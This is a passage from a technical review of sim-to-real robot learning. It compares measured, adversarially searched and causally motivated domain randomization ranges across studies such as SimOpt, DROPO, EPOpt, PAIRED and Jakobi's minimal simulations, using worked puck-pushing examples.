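| Inertia (resistance to turning) | 50 to 150% | They had estimated it from each part's shape |
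| Motor strength | 80 to 120% | It changes with wear |
| Battery voltage | 14.0 to 16.8 V | It depends on the charge |
| Delay | 0 to 40 ms | They had measured it, but it fluctuates |
| Foot friction | 0.5 to 1.25 | Typical for rubber feet on carpet |

Tan and colleagues made the inertia range two and a half times as wide as the mass range because they could weigh a leg but had to guess how its weight was distributed. They describe their ranges as "actual measurements plus small safety margins", although the margin is fairly large for the delay range, which reaches 40 ms.

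To find out what had closed the gap, they compared three groups of trotting controllers and ran the best three of each group three times on the robot. Controllers trained in the original simulator did well in simulation but badly on the robot, and adding random pushes to that simulator did not fix this. Controllers trained with pushes in the corrected simulator performed about equally well in simulation and on the robot, but only when both the motor and the delay had been corrected.

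He and Xu cite this work as showing that randomized dynamics alone were not enough. But the group that failed had trained with shoves of 130 to 220 newtons, not with randomized masses and friction. Tan and colleagues report that the two methods had similar effects in their experiments, so the conclusion is reasonable, but the comparison doesn't test it directly. Randomization was still useful once the simulator was accurate. With randomization and a policy that received only the body's tilt and rotation, the robot trotted more than three metres without falling in all nine runs.

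A cleaner test came from ANYmal, a larger four-legged robot whose motors drive its joints through springs. When Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues trained it for *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (2019), nobody had good equations for such a joint, and an existing model had nearly a hundred parameters. They spent more than a week tuning their own analytical model, but the policy trained on it could not take a single step on the real robot without falling. A policy trained with ideal, instantaneous motors failed in the same way.

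So they trained a small neural network to model the joint from data. For less than four minutes, ANYmal moved its feet up and down at different speeds while people disturbed it by hand. Recording its twelve joints 400 times a second gave more than a million samples. The network learned to predict a joint's torque from the joint's current position error and speed, and from their values 10 and 20 ms earlier. On movements made by the finished policies, the network's error averaged 0.97 newton metres, compared with 5.74 for the ideal motor model.

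With this network inside the simulator, the policies worked on the robot. ANYmal ran at 1.5 m/s, 25% faster than its previous record, and got up from all nine fallen positions the team tried. Training still varied link masses by up to 15% and centres of mass by up to 2 cm, because the design drawings left out cables and electronics. All three versions used the same training procedure and differed only in the joint model. Varying the body did not make the two policies with a bad joint model work on the robot.

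### When randomization made no difference

Xie, Da and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, went further and trained policies without randomizing dynamics. The policies walked on the real four-legged Laikago without the extra adaptation on hardware that an earlier team had needed for the same robot. The real robot could trot with 10 kg of added weight and tolerated a delay of 16 ms. The manufacturer's figure for the body's mass is typically within 5% of the true value, and the robot's actual delay is under 4 ms, so the simulator's errors were well within what the policy could tolerate.

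To understand why the earlier team had struggled, they made two design choices more like that team's. One set of policies no longer received an estimate of the body's speed. Another controlled joints four times as stiff. They trained each set with and without randomized mass, inertia, joint stiffness and delay. The limits below are averages over three simulated policies.

| Gait and design | Randomized? | Most added mass | Longest delay | Strongest sideways push | Worked on the real robot? |
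|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace, original | No | 20 kg | 17 ms | 43 N | Yes |
| Pace, no body speed | No | 18 kg | 12 ms | 22 N | No |
| Pace, no body speed | Yes | 9 kg | 38 ms | 13 N | No |
| Trot, original | No | 9 kg | 17 ms | 50 N | Yes |
| Trot, stiff joints | No | 18 kg | 17 ms | 18 N | No |
| Trot, stiff joints | Yes | 8 kg | 41 ms | 12 N | No |

Randomization more than doubled the delay the policies could survive, but the robot did not need the extra tolerance. It reduced the added mass they could carry, even though it also varied mass during training. With three policies per row, some of these differences are uncertain. For example, the 18 kg for the stiff trot has a standard deviation of 12 kg. No range could make up for the design faults. A policy that can't detect sideways drift will fall over sideways, and training it with sideways pushes did not help.

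Xie and colleagues conclude that randomization is "neither necessary nor sufficient" in some settings, and recommend it only for parameters that simulated tests have shown to matter. When they randomized only delay, up to 20 ms, the longest delay the policy could tolerate rose from 17 to 32 ms, both in simulation and on the real robot.

The result is more compatible with Tan's than it seems. Minitaur's delay of 15 to 19 ms is about where the Laikago policies began to fail. The two robots differ in other ways, but a team can ignore a delay of 4 ms and probably not one of 19 ms. Xie and colleagues found randomization "not necessary" for an accurately described robot doing moderate gaits, and they expected running and jumping to be harder.

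### SimOpt: run, compare, adjust

These teams used judgment to set the widths of the remaining ranges. Several methods calculate the ranges from recordings instead. One of them, SimOpt, introduced by Chebotar, Handa and colleagues in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop* (2018), alternates between the simulator and the robot.

1. The engineers choose a starting distribution, with an average and a spread for each parameter.
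2. The computer trains a policy on it.
3. The real robot runs that policy, three times per round in their experiments.
4. The simulator runs the same policy with thousands of parameter settings drawn from the distribution, and the computer scores how far each simulated run strays from the real ones.
5. The computer shifts the distribution towards the settings that strayed least, and the loop returns to step 2.

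In symbols, if D(ξ) is the mismatch between the real runs and a simulated run with parameters ξ, step 5 looks for the new distribution p′ that solves

min E[D(ξ)] with ξ drawn from p′, subject to KL(p′ ‖ p) ≤ ε.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much p′ differs from the old distribution p. The limit ε keeps each shift small because the current policy has trained only on p.

Chebotar and colleagues tried this on two real arms. One had to swing a peg on a soft rope into a hole. It missed at first, but after two rounds it succeeded in 18 of 20 trials. The other opened a drawer in all 20 trials after one round. In simulation, they also found that starting with a wide range could prevent the policy from learning the task. When a cabinet's position varied with a standard deviation of 2 cm, the policy learned to open its drawer, but at 10 cm it only learned to reach the handle.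 SimOpt started with a narrow distribution and moved it to a cabinet 22 cm away in five rounds.

SimOpt finds the right center for a range more reliably than the right width. Its objective is an average mismatch, which is lowest when all the probability is on the single best-matching setting, so enough updates would shrink any range towards a point. The width that remains depends partly on the starting width, the limit ε and when the engineers stop, so it does not measure how uncertain they should still be.

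### BayesSim: a belief in the strict sense

Ramos, Possas and Fox (2019), in *BayesSim*, explicitly treat the range as a belief and update it with Bayes' rule. They draw many parameter settings from a wide initial range (the prior) and simulate each one. A model then learns to infer, from a summary of the simulated robot's motion, which settings could have produced it. Given a recording of the actual robot, the model returns a probability distribution over the settings (the posterior), and the policy trains on samples from that distribution.

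Their simplest example is a cart that balances a pole of unknown length and mass. The recorded motion fits either a long, light pole or a short, heavy one, and the posterior has a peak for each. Separate ranges for length and mass could not express this, because they would also include poles that are both long and heavy, which the recording makes unlikely.

Ramos and colleagues also compared the posterior with a wide friction range of 0.1 to 1.0 on two robot arm tasks. The wide range worked very well when the arm could keep pushing an object and correct its course. When the arm had one shot at sliding a puck to a target, the wide range did very poorly, and the posterior did much better near the true friction. This matches the arithmetic of the single push. However, the "real" recordings came from the same simulator, set to the true values, so the experiments did not test BayesSim on effects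 that the simulator lacked.

### DROPO: how much scatter to explain

DROPO, the method that Tiboni and colleagues tested on the hockey puck, fits the width as well as the average, and it needs only recordings made beforehand. A person can guide the arm by hand to make them. The computer places the simulated robot in a recorded state, applies the recorded action under many different parameter settings, and looks at where the robot ends up. It then adjusts the distribution to make the outcome that really followed as probable as possible. For a single measured quantity, the score to maximise is

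−½ · [log(σ² + ε) + (s − m)² / (σ² + ε)],

where s is the recorded outcome, m and σ² are the average and variance of the simulated outcomes, and ε is an allowance for measurement error. The first term penalizes a wide spread. The second penalizes a recorded outcome far from the middle, and less so if the spread is wide.

Suppose an engineer gives a real puck the same push of u = 0.3 five times and it stops after 0.86, 0.94, 1.00, 1.07 and 1.15 m. Since it slides u/μ metres, these distances correspond to friction coefficients of 0.35, 0.32, 0.30, 0.28 and 0.26. A method that finds the single best match returns 0.30, while a likelihood fit returns about 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.03, because that spread makes all five results likely.

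But the scatter might come from the camera that measured the distances. Their standard deviation is about 10 cm, so if the engineer sets ε to allow for 10 cm of camera error, the fit attributes all the scatter to the camera and leaves friction almost no range. The same five pushes can therefore produce a moderate range or almost none, depending on ε. In tests by Tiboni and colleagues, DROPO treated noise as variation in the robot and made the ranges too wide when ε was too small, and it returned single values when ε was too large. They recommend raising ε until the simulated motion stops getting closer to the recording.

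On the real hockey puck, the fitted ranges were very narrow. The distribution for the puck's mass had a mean of 111 grams and a standard deviation of 0.2 grams. DROID, an earlier method that returns practically single values, did about as well. Both beat uniform ranges, so almost all the benefit in this task came from finding the right values rather than from the remaining width.

Another experiment makes it harder to read a fitted range as a belief about its parameter. Tiboni and colleagues took a simulated one-legged robot, made its torso 1 kg too light in the training simulator, and did not let DROPO correct the torso. DROPO changed the other three masses to compensate. For one part that weighed 2.71 kg, the fitted distribution had a mean of 3.18 kg and a standard deviation of 0.21 kg. DROPO cuts distributions off at two standard deviations, so training never included the true mass. The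 policies still did almost as well as one trained on the correct robot. The fitted distribution described which simulated robots move like the target robot, even though it was wrong about that part's mass.

### BayRn and a comparison

BayRn, which Muratore and colleagues published in 2021, chooses ranges by how well the trained policy performs on the target robot, not by matching the robot's motion. *Online vs. Offline Adaptive Domain Randomization Benchmark* (Tiboni, Arndt and colleagues, 2023) explains that BayRn trains a policy on one set of range limits and records the policy's score on that robot. It then uses a statistical model of the scores so far to choose the next limits. The final ranges are therefore not estimates of mass or friction. Engineers must be able to score the task on the real hardware, which SimOpt and DROPO do not require.

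The benchmark compares BayRn, SimOpt, DROPO and DROID on four simulated robots with 4 to 30 unknown parameters. A second simulation stood in for reality. Some tests added sensor noise, and others fixed some parameters at values that were 20% too low. SimOpt and BayRn are online methods, which run each new policy on the robot to collect more data, while DROPO and DROID are offline methods, which use existing recordings. Each of the four methods got at most five short runs, about ten seconds of movement in total.

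DROPO had the highest average score, and with exact or merely noisy data it solved every task from a single run. SimOpt usually did so within five runs, but on the humanoid, the hardest robot, noise or uncorrectable simulator errors could produce a bad intermediate policy, which then collected poor data for the next round. BayRn did best on the simplest robot when the simulator had uncorrectable errors, but it failed on robots with many parameters. DROID replays a recording from start to finish, so its simulated robot could fall over early and make the rest of the comparison useless. DROPO avoids this by repeatedly resetting the simulation to the recorded state.

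That advantage depends on knowing the robot's complete state at every moment, which is easy in simulation but often impossible with something like a swinging rope. DROPO also took longer and had to be run several times to choose ε. Three of the benchmark's five authors had created DROPO. The results are a fair guide to how the methods fail, but they can't show which would do best on real hardware.

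### Recent work on actuators

Since 2025, several teams have concentrated on actuators, the motors and gears that Tan and Hwangbo found to be the main obstacle. *ASAP* (2025), by Tairan He and colleagues, records a humanoid's movements and trains a second network to correct the commands in the simulator until the simulated robot moves as the real one did. The policy then trains further in the corrected simulator. He and Xu report the method's use for agile whole-body movements on the Unitree G1 humanoid. *Towards Bridging the Gap* (2025), by Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter, also studies legged robots and identifies an actuator model from recorded commands and responses.

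In *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning*, Yamamori, Ishihara and colleagues (2026) make the robot match the simulator, rather than the other way around. The simulator treats each joint as an ideal spring and damper. On the robot, a controller in each joint calculates 500 times a second how that ideal joint would move, and drives the motor to follow that motion. Another component estimates and cancels friction and outside loads. The engineers need only a rough measurement of each motor's torque, inertia and damping, which they get by letting a pendulum swing freely.

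On a seven-joint arm tracing a figure of eight, Yamamori and colleagues reduced the hand's average distance from its simulated path from 37 mm with the factory controller to 1.3 mm. A simpler controller that they had tuned by hand reached 4.7 mm. They also tried ASAP on the arm and found it not much better than the factory controller, because its corrections were large enough to destabilize training. This is weak evidence against ASAP, since a rival team implemented it on a robot it was not designed for. A wheeled robot and a humanoid also worked without further training, but the team gives no success rates for them.

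If measurement replaced randomization, Yamamori and colleagues' ranges should be narrow. Some are, such as joint friction on the wheeled robot, which varies by only 10% either way. But joint stiffness varies from 0.3 to 3 times its standard value, even though the new controller is supposed to hold stiffness fixed. Handa and colleagues started from the same interval for a completely different robot, a hand. Yamamori and colleagues give no reason for the interval, and it looks more like a convention than a belief about their robot.

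### Wear, temperature and the next robot

One objection to measuring first is that a robot changes after engineers measure it. Motors wear, joints warm up, and batteries run down. Two robots of the same model are also never identical. Yamamori and colleagues make this objection to actuator models in general, since engineers have to collect new data whenever a motor ages or someone replaces it.

Supporters of measurement can answer that the range should cover the measured spread. Tan's battery range does this, since it covers a battery's voltages at different levels of charge. DROPO can do it too if the recordings contain the variation. When Tiboni and colleagues kept changing a simulated robot's masses while recording it, DROPO's fit recovered how much the masses had varied.

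This answer requires much more measurement, though. However much data an engineer collects from one robot, it can't show how much other robots differ from it. Suppose motor strength differs between robots with a standard deviation of 5%, and the engineer measures one with an error of 1%. For that robot, a range of 2% either way is enough. For the next robot from the factory, the standard deviation of the error is √(5² + 5² + 1²), or about 7%, so the range should be about 14% either way. Tan and colleagues took apart one Minitaur and report no measurements of worn motors, so their 20% allowance for motor strength was an educated guess.

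Policies have sometimes kept working after changes to the robot that nobody measured. Hwangbo and colleagues used theirs on ANYmal for more than three months without retraining, while the robot received about 2 kg of equipment and a replacement drive with a spring three times as stiff as the original. They report that all the policies continued to perform robustly but give no failure counts. The randomization ranges they describe for the body do not cover a stiffer spring, so the policies must have tolerated it for some other reason. A walking robot gets constant feedback and can correct a small error with the next step.

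A robot that pushes the puck only once cannot correct its error after the push. If it trained with a friction coefficient of exactly 0.30 and the table wears to 0.33, the puck stops 9 cm short every time. Measuring the friction again would fix this, but widening the range would not.

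## The case for searching the ranges for the settings that defeat the policy

Whether engineers choose wide ranges or measure the robot first, they usually sample each range evenly. Critics argue that even sampling spends most of the training on settings the policy already handles well. If the difficult settings fill a quarter of one parameter's range, only a quarter of the episodes give useful practice. If the policy struggles only when two parameters are both in their difficult quarter, the share falls to one in 16, and with eight parameters it is about one in 65,000. The sampler should therefore look for settings where the policy does badly and sample them more often. OpenAI's ADR also looks for difficult settings, but only at the ends of each range.

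### Average return, the worst fraction and a trained opponent

A policy can have a high average return and still fail in a tenth of the simulated worlds. In *EPOpt*, Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016) therefore train on the fraction of settings where the policy does worst. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) train a second policy, the adversary, whose reward is the negative of the robot's.

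| Objective | What training maximizes | What the designer chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Average return | E[R(π, ξ)], with ξ drawn from p | The ranges |
| Return over the worst fraction | E[R(π, ξ)], counting only settings where R(π, ξ) ≤ Q | The ranges and the fraction ε |
| Return against a trained opponent | The minimum over ω of E[R(π, ω)] | The adversary's largest force |

Here Q is the return that the policy falls below in a fraction ε of the settings, and ω is the adversary's policy. When ε is 1, the objective is the ordinary average, and as ε shrinks towards zero, it approaches the worst case.

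For the one-push puck with friction between a and b, the worst-case error is smallest when the longest overshoot equals the longest shortfall, which gives u = 2ab/(a + b). For the range 0.1 to 0.5, u is 0.167, compared with 0.201 for the push that does best on average. The largest error falls from 1.01 m to 0.67 m. But on a table with friction 0.3, in the middle of the range, the puck falls further short, stopping at 0.56 m instead of 0.67 m.

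EPOpt applies the same idea to a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward. In each round, the program draws 240 combinations of torso mass, ground friction, joint damping and inertia, and runs the policy once with each. With ε at 0.1, it discards the best 216 runs and updates the policy from the other 24. Rajeswaran and colleagues found that a small ε made learning unstable at the start, so they used all the runs for the first 100 rounds. They then tested the policies on a grid of settings.

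| Training | Mean return | Median | 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| One average setting | 1,710 | 1,323 | 414 |
| All settings (ε = 1) | 3,224 | 3,461 | 1,354 |
| Worst 10% | 3,063 | 3,286 | 2,848 |
| Worst 5% | 2,889 | 2,939 | 2,633 |

A return of about 2,500 roughly means the robot hops for the whole episode without falling. The policy trained on the average had the best mean return but fell short of 2,500 in more than a quarter of the tests. Training on the worst 10% of runs lowered the mean return by 5% and more than doubled the 10th percentile. Training on the worst 5% lowered both figures, perhaps because it left only 12 runs per round to learn from.

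He and Xu treat both methods as domain randomization aimed at the lower tail of the distribution. They judge that this caution helps when the real conditions are unknown and failure has serious consequences, but otherwise sacrifices performance needlessly. It reduced the hopper's performance only slightly. EPOpt can also update its ranges from runs on the target robot, so an engineer can combine measuring with searching.

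At every step, Pinto and colleagues' adversary receives the robot's state and applies forces to chosen points, such as the hopper's foot, instead of setting parameters. They reason that a modeling error acts like an extra force. Unexpected friction, for example, is a force against the direction of motion. Training alternates between improving the robot's policy against a fixed adversary and improving the adversary against a fixed policy. The hopper's adversary learned to push the foot sideways when it was in the air and to lift it when it was on the ground, which reduces its grip.

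Policies trained against an adversary that applied forces coped better with changed mass and friction than policies trained without any disturbance, even though mass and friction had not varied in training. Adversarial training can thus prepare a policy for changes in some parameters that the designer didn't randomize. The comparison doesn't show that chosen forces work better than random ones, because no policy was trained with random forces. All the tests were in simulation.

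### How active domain randomization finds hard settings

Mehta and colleagues keep the usual simulator parameters and learn where inside their ranges to sample. Active domain randomization works as follows.

1. The designer supplies the ranges and a reference environment, which is the simulator at its default settings.
2. Ten or fifteen small networks, the samplers, each propose a setting. They move through the ranges in small steps.
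3. The policy attempts the task in each proposed world and, for comparison, in the reference environment.
4. Another network, the discriminator, examines a run and estimates the probability D that it came from a randomized world.
5. The sampler that proposed the world earns log D, so it earns most when the run is easy to tell from a reference run.
6. The policy learns from the randomized runs, using the ordinary task reward. The discriminator learns from runs of both kinds. The samplers learn from their own rewards, plus a term that keeps them apart so that they do not all propose the same setting.

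As the policy gets better in a region, its runs there should grow more similar to the reference runs. The samplers then receive less reward in that region and move elsewhere.

The discriminator measures differences in behavior, though, which are only a proxy for difficulty. A policy that correctly pushes harder on a rough table also behaves differently from the reference, so a sampler could keep earning reward for a setting the policy already handles well. The method should therefore work better for parameters a policy can ignore than for those it has to identify.

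### A moon lander, a sliding puck and a real arm

The simplest test uses LunarLander, a two-dimensional game in which a policy must land a spacecraft softly. Only the strength of the main engine varies, from 8 to 20, with a default of 13. Weak engines make landing harder. Mehta and colleagues compared a policy trained only at 13, one trained evenly across the whole range, one trained on a hand-picked hard region of 8 to 11, and one trained with active domain randomization.

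All four policies could land with engine strengths above 12. Below that, the default policy and the one trained evenly across the full range failed at the weaker settings, while active domain randomization did nearly as well as the policy trained only on a hand-picked range of 8 to 11. The hand-picked policy also did better over the full range than the evenly trained one.

Concentrating on hard cases is probably safest in tasks where mastering them also teaches the easy ones. A lander that can manage with a weak engine can use a strong one gently, but a robot that has practiced pushing pucks only on ice has not learned how hard to push on carpet.

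The samplers had an advantage over any fixed range because the difficult region moved during training. They sampled almost evenly for the first 650,000 steps, then concentrated on strong engines, where the policy had developed a weakness. After the policy recovered, they moved to weak engines. An engineer who fixed the range at 8 to 11 would have missed the first weakness.

In the puck test, a simulated three-jointed arm pushes a puck to a target. The puck's friction and damping ranged from 0.67 to 1.0 times the default in training and from 0.5 to 0.67 times the default in the tests. At the default, the puck stops as soon as the arm stops pushing. At low values it keeps sliding, which happened in only a quarter of the training worlds. The samplers favored those worlds, and the resulting policy outperformed one trained with uniform sampling in all but one of the test regions outside the training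 range. Its results also varied less between runs. The policy trained with uniform sampling learned to handle the slippery puck early on but later lost the skill.

Mehta and colleagues then ran both kinds of policy on a small 3D-printed arm without further training. The tasks were reaching a point and pushing a puck. They varied the strength of the real motors or the friction of the puck and ran 125 trials per method in each condition. Active domain randomization did as well as even sampling or better, and its results were more consistent. They trained five policies with each method, so the test accounts for differences between training runs better than many robot experiments do. But they compared active domain randomization only with even sampling, so the test does not show whether the discriminator finds better settings than training on the worst runs would.

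### Searching for goals and settings together

A setting can be easy for one goal and hard for another. Raparthy, Mehta and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Automatic Curricula via Self-Supervised Active Domain Randomization*, therefore search for both at once. They use two policies named Alice and Bob. Alice moves the arm in the reference environment and eventually signals a stop, and the state reached becomes the goal. The simulator then resets, the samplers choose new physical settings, and Bob has to reach the same goal. If Alice takes time tₐ and Bob takes time t_b, Alice's reward is

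v · max(0, t_b − tₐ),

where v is a scaling constant. The samplers earn the same reward, which replaces the discriminator. It is large for a goal that is quick to reach in the default world and slow to reach in the randomized one. Alice moves the arm with an older copy of Bob's policy, so the goals stay fairly close to what Bob can do.

On the real arm, this method beat uniform sampling and a version of the game that varied only the goals. On the real puck task, it did not beat the original active domain randomization, but that comparison is weak. The earlier team had lubricated the table and roughened the puck with paper, and Raparthy and colleagues couldn't get into their lab to repeat both tests under the same conditions.

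Another experiment deliberately included friction values so low that the simulation became unstable. Uniform sampling kept drawing these values, but the learned samplers avoided them. This is encouraging, but the reward formula doesn't guarantee it. Alice's success in the default world doesn't show that anyone could succeed in Bob's. If Bob cannot finish, t_b reaches its maximum and the samplers earn a high reward.

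### Impossible settings and timid policies

A search for settings that defeat the policy easily finds impossible ones. When Mehta and colleagues first ran the lander test, they set the engine range at 6 to 20. Below about 8, the lander hits the ground too fast whatever the policy does. Uniform sampling would have spent about a seventh of its episodes there. The samplers concentrated on that region, and the policies trained on those settings were useless. The team had to check which settings the samplers had chosen and raise the lower limit to 8 by hand. They count it as a benefit that the samplers exposed a bad range before anyone used a robot.

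The same problem arises when an adversary applies forces. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, trained an adversary to twist the joints of a simulated hopper. Over 300 rounds, they raised its strength from a tenth of the hopper's strength to equal it. At full strength the adversary made hopping impossible, and the hopper's reward dropped to zero for the rest of training. Pinto and colleagues had warned that an adversary that is too strong can always prevent success.

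An impossible setting can also make the policy worse in the possible ones. Suppose the puck robot can push no harder than u = 0.3, and friction ranges from 0.2 to 0.8. On any surface with friction above 0.3, the puck stops short of 1 m whatever the robot does. The largest error is at 0.8, where even a full push moves the puck only 0.38 m. Training for the worst case therefore makes the robot push at full strength every time, so on a table with friction 0.2 the puck slides 1.5 m, though a weaker push would have stopped it at 1 m.

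More often, the policy becomes too cautious. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, trained a walking policy against an adversary that disturbed it at every step. It performed worse in undisturbed simulation than a policy trained with ordinary domain randomization. They think that constant attacks are easy to recognize, so the policy learns to move defensively all the time instead of fixing its weak points.

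### Rewarding regret

Dennis and colleagues propose searching for settings where the policy has high regret. Regret is how far the policy falls short of the best achievable result in the same world, so an impossible setting has zero regret because the best possible policy fails there too. In the puck example, the push with the smallest maximum regret is 0.24. Its error is never more than 0.2 m greater than that of the best available push. The robot would have learned the same push by minimizing worst-case error if the designer had ended the range at 0.3, where the task stops being possible.

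In a real problem, nobody knows the best achievable return. Dennis and colleagues' method, PAIRED, estimates it with a second policy, the antagonist. An adversary builds a world, the robot's policy and the antagonist each attempt it, and regret is

regret = U(antagonist) − U(robot's policy),

where U is the total reward. In practice they take the antagonist's best run and the average of the policy's runs. The adversary and the antagonist learn to increase regret, while the policy learns to reduce it. If the reward favors quick solutions, the adversary gains most from the easiest world in which the antagonist succeeds and the policy fails, so the worlds get harder gradually.

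Dennis and colleagues also prove that minimizing the largest regret yields a policy that succeeds in every world where success is possible, provided that such a policy exists and every success is worth clearly more than every failure. Neither the average nor the worst-case objective guarantees this. However, the proof applies to true regret, and an antagonist gives only an estimate. If the antagonist also fails in a difficult but solvable world, the estimated regret is zero and the adversary earns no reward for proposing that world.

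The policy trained with PAIRED solved Labyrinth, one of the simulated mazes that no policy had trained on, in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for the policy trained with a worst-case adversary and none for the one trained with uniform sampling. On the hopper, PAIRED's regret-driven adversary kept the task possible, and the resulting policy coped better with new masses and friction.

More recently, *TRACED* (2025) applied the idea to walking, using approximate regret to choose among terrains described by eight parameters, including roughness, stump height and stair spacing. Its simulated two-legged walker did better across six unfamiliar terrains after 10,000 training updates than every rival method did after 20,000. The walker moves in two dimensions, and the result concerns terrain, so it provides little evidence about errors in a simulator's motors or sensors.

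Parameswaran, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *FCTS*, study a more realistic case, a four-legged robot, though they search for failures without calculating regret. They run a policy 512 times on test terrain and find the place where it most often stops. A language model receives the robot's pose, the shape of the ground and the cause of the failure, and writes new terrain that reproduces the obstacle, varies it, and combines the two. Each training run uses half new terrain and half older terrain, to keep the policy from forgetting.

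FCTS avoids useless terrain by scoring the trained policies. It trains each new policy further along three trial paths and measures how far the resulting policies get on a fixed set of test terrains. An uncrossable wall might cause many failures, but if training on it doesn't improve the policy, that branch of the search gets a low score. On simulated courses built from scans of construction sites, FCTS raised the success rate from the best earlier method's 28.4% to 85.8% on a medium course, and from 14.9% to 44.7% on a hard one. Parameswaran and colleagues report that the policies also worked on a physical robot.

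### Limiting the opponent

The alternative is to keep the worst-case objective and restrict the adversary. Zhang and colleagues penalize their adversary by a fixed amount for every time step at which it interferes, so it saves its attacks for moments when the robot is vulnerable, such as the first step onto a staircase. The adversary can disturb the robot's sensor readings, commands and joint strength, within the same limits as the domain randomization they compare it with.

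In simulation, a policy trained with domain randomization succeeded in 94.4% of runs with random disturbances, but in none of the runs where an adversary chose disturbances within the same limits. This strongly supports searching the ranges, since a policy can look safe under even sampling and still have weaknesses that random draws almost never expose. It doesn't show that those weaknesses will cause failures in the real world, because disturbances from stairs and gravel aren't timed to make the policy fail.

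Zhang and colleagues tested that on a real Unitree G1 humanoid, with 20 attempts on each type of ground.

| Ground | Domain randomization | Limited adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 55% | 90% |
| Stairs | 45% | 85% |
| Gravel | 70% | 90% |
| Sand | 70% | 90% |
| Grass | 80% | 95% |

The difference on grass is three attempts out of 20 and could be luck. Overall, 90 successes in 100 attempts, compared with 64, is a substantial improvement. The designer has to try several penalty values to find the right one, because the adversary attacked indiscriminately when the penalty was too low and too rarely to teach the policy anything when it was too high.

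In *Taming the Adversary*, Lee and Lee (2026) try to remove that choice. Their adversary maximizes the robot's accumulated cost divided by the accumulated square of the applied force. It gains from pushing harder only if the cost grows by a larger percentage than the squared force does. On a simulated double pendulum, this method gave the lowest cost of those they compared at every level of force, including one beyond the training limit. The advantage was smaller on an easier single pendulum. The designer no longer has to weigh force against cost, but still sets the largest force allowed.

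### The boundary matters more

All the methods that search fixed ranges change how often training samples each setting, but the designer still chooses the limits. When training optimizes average performance, a badly chosen limit often does little harm because unlikely settings carry little weight. Worst-case training removes this protection because it focuses on the hardest settings, however unlikely they are.

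Suppose a designer expects the puck's friction to lie between 0.2 and 0.4, and adds a 1% chance that it is 0.1 to be safe. The push with the best average result drops from 0.277 to 0.264. The push with the smallest worst-case error drops from 0.267 to 0.160, and on a table with friction 0.3 the puck now stops at 0.53 m instead of 0.89 m. The worst-case formula contains only the two ends of the range, so how likely the designer thought the lower end was has no effect. Training on a worst fraction falls between average and worst-case training, depending on ε.

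Regret protects the policy against range limits that make the task impossible, but not against limits that are merely unrealistic. Landing a spacecraft with an engine strength of 8 is possible, so a search will spend time on that setting even if no such engine exists. Whoever sets the range therefore still needs to know which engine strengths are realistic.

Searching also makes the configuration file a poorer record of what the policy trained on. With even sampling, the line "engine strength: 8 to 20" shows that a quarter of the episodes used a strength between 8 and 11. With learned samplers, that share depends on the policy's weaknesses during that training run, and an engineer can find it only by saving the settings the samplers drew.

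## The case for reading randomization as causal intervention

Advocates of wide, measured and adversarial ranges disagree about how to set a range, but each applies one rule to every parameter. On the causal view, designers should first ask whether a parameter affects what the robot ought to do. The puck's colour doesn't affect this, so they can vary it far beyond anything real to make it useless as a cue. Varying friction changes the problem the robot has to solve, because the right action depends on it.

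### Jakobi's minimal simulations

In the 1990s, Nick Jakobi evolved robot controllers in simulation. A program scored a population of small neural networks, bred new ones from the best, and repeated this for thousands of generations. Because detailed simulators were slow to run and hard to build, *Running Across the Reality Gap* (Jakobi, 1998) recommends modelling only what the behaviour needs and making everything else unreliable.

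1. Define the behaviour precisely, including the conditions in which the robot must perform it.
2. List the real-world features that matter to the behaviour. Jakobi calls these the base set.
3. Model how these features affect each other and respond to the controller. The model has to be right only while the robot is behaving correctly.
4. Model how they affect the robot's sensors.
5. Design a test that gives full marks only to controllers that succeed reliably over many trials.
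6. From trial to trial, randomize everything else that reaches the sensors, until no controller that depends on it can succeed reliably.
7. Randomize the base set too, enough that successful controllers can cope with the simulator's errors, but not so much that none evolve.

The ranges from steps 6 and 7 would look the same in a configuration file. But step 6 makes controllers ignore a feature, and there is no upper limit on how much that feature can vary. Step 7 makes controllers cope with changes in a feature they still depend on, which fails if the feature varies too much.

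Jakobi tried the method on a robot about 30 cm long, with eight legs and sixteen motors, that had to wander around and avoid obstacles. Predicting what happens when legs clash or the belly drags is very difficult, so the simulation did not attempt it. It added up the movements of the legs on each side, and even a leg in the air contributed a little to the robot's speed. This is physically wrong, but controllers scored best by lifting the legs that moved the wrong way and planting the others firmly, which is also how real walking works. Evolution took about 14 hours and simulated more than 11 weeks of testing. The controllers then made the real robot walk, turn away from objects and back off when it bumped into something.

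The eight-legged robot's simulation used neither kind of randomization, so its success is not evidence for randomization. Its sensor signals were too simple to contain anything irrelevant, and Jakobi judged the leg model accurate enough to need no variation. The real robot had no sensors to record its leg positions, so Jakobi reports that the transfer worked but gives no measurements. The task was also forgiving, since an early bug applied the penalty for losing balance at random and the resulting controllers still worked on the robot.

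### How randomizing a variable removes a false cue

Causal inference can express Jakobi's distinction formally. In a structural causal model, each variable is a function of its direct causes plus some noise. A diagram of the model has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. An intervention sets a variable from outside, which replaces its function and deletes the arrows into it. The notation do(colour = red) means that someone painted the object red rather than found it red.

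Suppose a lab has two tables for the puck task, a blue one with friction 0.2 and a white one with friction 0.4. The choice of table determines both colour and friction, and friction determines the right push, so colour correlates with the right push without affecting it. A robot that trains on both tables and sees colour will push for a friction of 0.2 on blue and 0.4 on white, and the puck will stop on the mark every time. On a white table with friction 0.2, the same robot will push twice as hard as it should, and the puck will slide 2 m.

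Suppose a simulator instead draws the colour at random in every episode, regardless of the friction. This intervention deletes the arrow from table to colour, so colour carries no information about friction. The best single push becomes 0.24, and the puck stops at 1.2 m on the slippery surface and 0.6 m on the rough one, whatever their colours. Across all combinations of colour and friction, the largest error falls from 1 m to 0.4 m. However, the robot now misses every time in the original lab, where it previously made no errors. Breaking a correlation therefore helps only if the correlation will not hold where the robot will work.

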